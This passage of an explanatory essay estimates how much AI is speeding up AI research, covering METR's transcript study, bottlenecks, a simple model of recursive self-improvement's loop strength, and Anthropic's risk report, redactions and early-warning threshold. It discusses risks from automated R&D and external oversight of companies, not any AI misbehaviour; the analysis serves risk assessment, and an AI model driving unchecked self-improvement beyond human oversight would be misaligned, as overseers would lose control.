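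Records of AI use allow another kind of estimate. Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see whether they could set an upper limit on productivity gains. The method compares an estimate of how long each task would have taken by hand with the time people actually spent. This gives an upper limit because people give AI many small jobs they would never have done themselves, such as making a chart nobody needed, and the method counts the hours those jobs would have taken as time saved.

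### From faster people to a faster company

A twelvefold gain for individuals can mean only a twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time, so it is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI finished its half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. As AI speeds up some parts of a project, the parts it does not speed up, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what a puzzling result means, take up a larger share of the total time.

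Researchers in one company also share computers. If each of them can now write ten experiments in the time one used to take, but the company has enough chips to run only twice as many as before, most of the new experiments must wait. Using AI to choose better experiments helps, but Kirgis and colleagues found AI agents weakest at making that choice. Extra research has diminishing returns too, because teams try the most promising ideas first and may duplicate one another's work.

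For these reasons, doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy also distinguishes the two, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and its threshold concerns the pace of progress. The 12-fold figure from the polls and METR's 1.9 are estimates of different quantities, so both could be right, though the polls are doubtful for other reasons.

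An overall trend can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd gives the example of AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. A research laboratory may show the same pattern if its fastest-moving fields, such as coding, make up a growing share of its benchmarks.

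### The strength of the feedback loop

Even knowing the current pace exactly would not tell us whether the loop of recursive self-improvement will speed up or level off. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR about a paper that models whether the loop's feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

The central quantity in such a model is the strength of the loop, r, meaning the size of the further gain that each gain produces. Suppose somebody finds a method that makes a laboratory's AI 10% better at research, and r is 0.5. The better AI then helps to find improvements worth another 5%, those lead to another 2.5%, and so on. If one simply adds up the gains, the total is

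10% × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 10% / (1 − r) = 20%

The loop doubles the original gain and then settles. With a strength of 0.8 it multiplies the gain by five, and with 0.9 by ten. At a strength of 1, every round adds another 10% and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before. Small errors near 1 therefore matter a great deal, because an estimate of 0.9 that is off by 0.1 could mean the loop multiplies the gain by five or increases it without limit.

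The strength of the loop, r, depends on how much each step improves the next. If AI that is 10% better raises the amount of useful research by 8%, and 10% more research improves the next AI by 5%, then r is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Automating more kinds of research would raise r, while diminishing returns and a shortage of chips for experiments would lower it. In arguing for an intelligence explosion, Good took for granted that r is at least 1 and stays there.

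METR's finding does not establish this. Suppose that people, chips and other outside sources would improve a laboratory's models by 10 points a year. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would double those gains, so the models would improve by a steady 20 points a year. A laboratory that had no loop and then gained this one would look twice as fast, without an explosion following. A measured doubling of the pace is therefore compatible with an estimate of r below 1.

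METR's figures give a rough estimate of r. If the pace without AI would have been 1.18 and feedback raised it to 1.9, the formula gives r = 1 − 1.18/1.9, or about 0.4. This assumes that the feedback has already had its full effect, which is unlikely after a single year because training a model takes months. If only the first round has taken effect, the 0.72 that AI added comes directly from the 1.18, and r is 0.72/1.18, or about 0.6. With METR's upper figure of 3 for the pace and the same 80% share, the first-round calculation gives about 1.1. These results suggest that the loop settles, but they don't rule out continued acceleration. The calculation also assumes that there was no feedback before October 2025.

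Seeing whether the pace keeps rising over several rounds of self-improvement would provide better evidence. METR saw signs that some growth rates were still increasing. It found no bottleneck in methods, data or computing power that seemed likely to stop progress over the following 12 months, although it was not confident and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. thezvi remarks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but this assumes that the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating, which one year of data cannot show. Naam's objection that benchmarks mislead people about real work also applies here. If AI is improving faster on checkable tasks than at research as a whole, the loop is weaker than the index suggests.

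### What companies report

Companies know more about their own pace than they publish. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

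On 10 November, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration the company expects from them, and that METR could not describe the forecasts it had seen. Relying on expectations is reasonable because a benchmark trend reveals faster research only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards. But the public can test little if it cannot examine the forecasts.

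Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. The argument is somewhat convincing for details of training methods, but less so for totals, such as the share of computing power that goes to experiments, because a rival would learn little from them about how to use its own computing power.

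Companies could publish several figures that would help outsiders separate AI's contribution from other causes of progress. A company could report its unreleased models' scores on a fixed set of tasks and the dates it finished training them. It could also publish how many researchers it employs, how they divide their time, and how its computing power is split between training, experiments and running AI agents. A rising share of research spending on computing power rather than wages would suggest that AI was taking over work from people. None of these figures would be enough alone. For instance, OpenAI's estimates of the share of its research tasks that agents complete do not measure how much faster the company's models improve as a result.

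A company could also choose some of its projects at random, have them use last year's model for a month, and compare their progress with that of the others. This experiment would slow some work, and staff might resist it, as METR's developers did. But unlike polls or counts of code, it would measure AI's effect on whole projects, including the time spent waiting for chips and colleagues.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, but a company could show it to auditors or government officials without publishing it. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this. According to Bot Mutiny, however, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.
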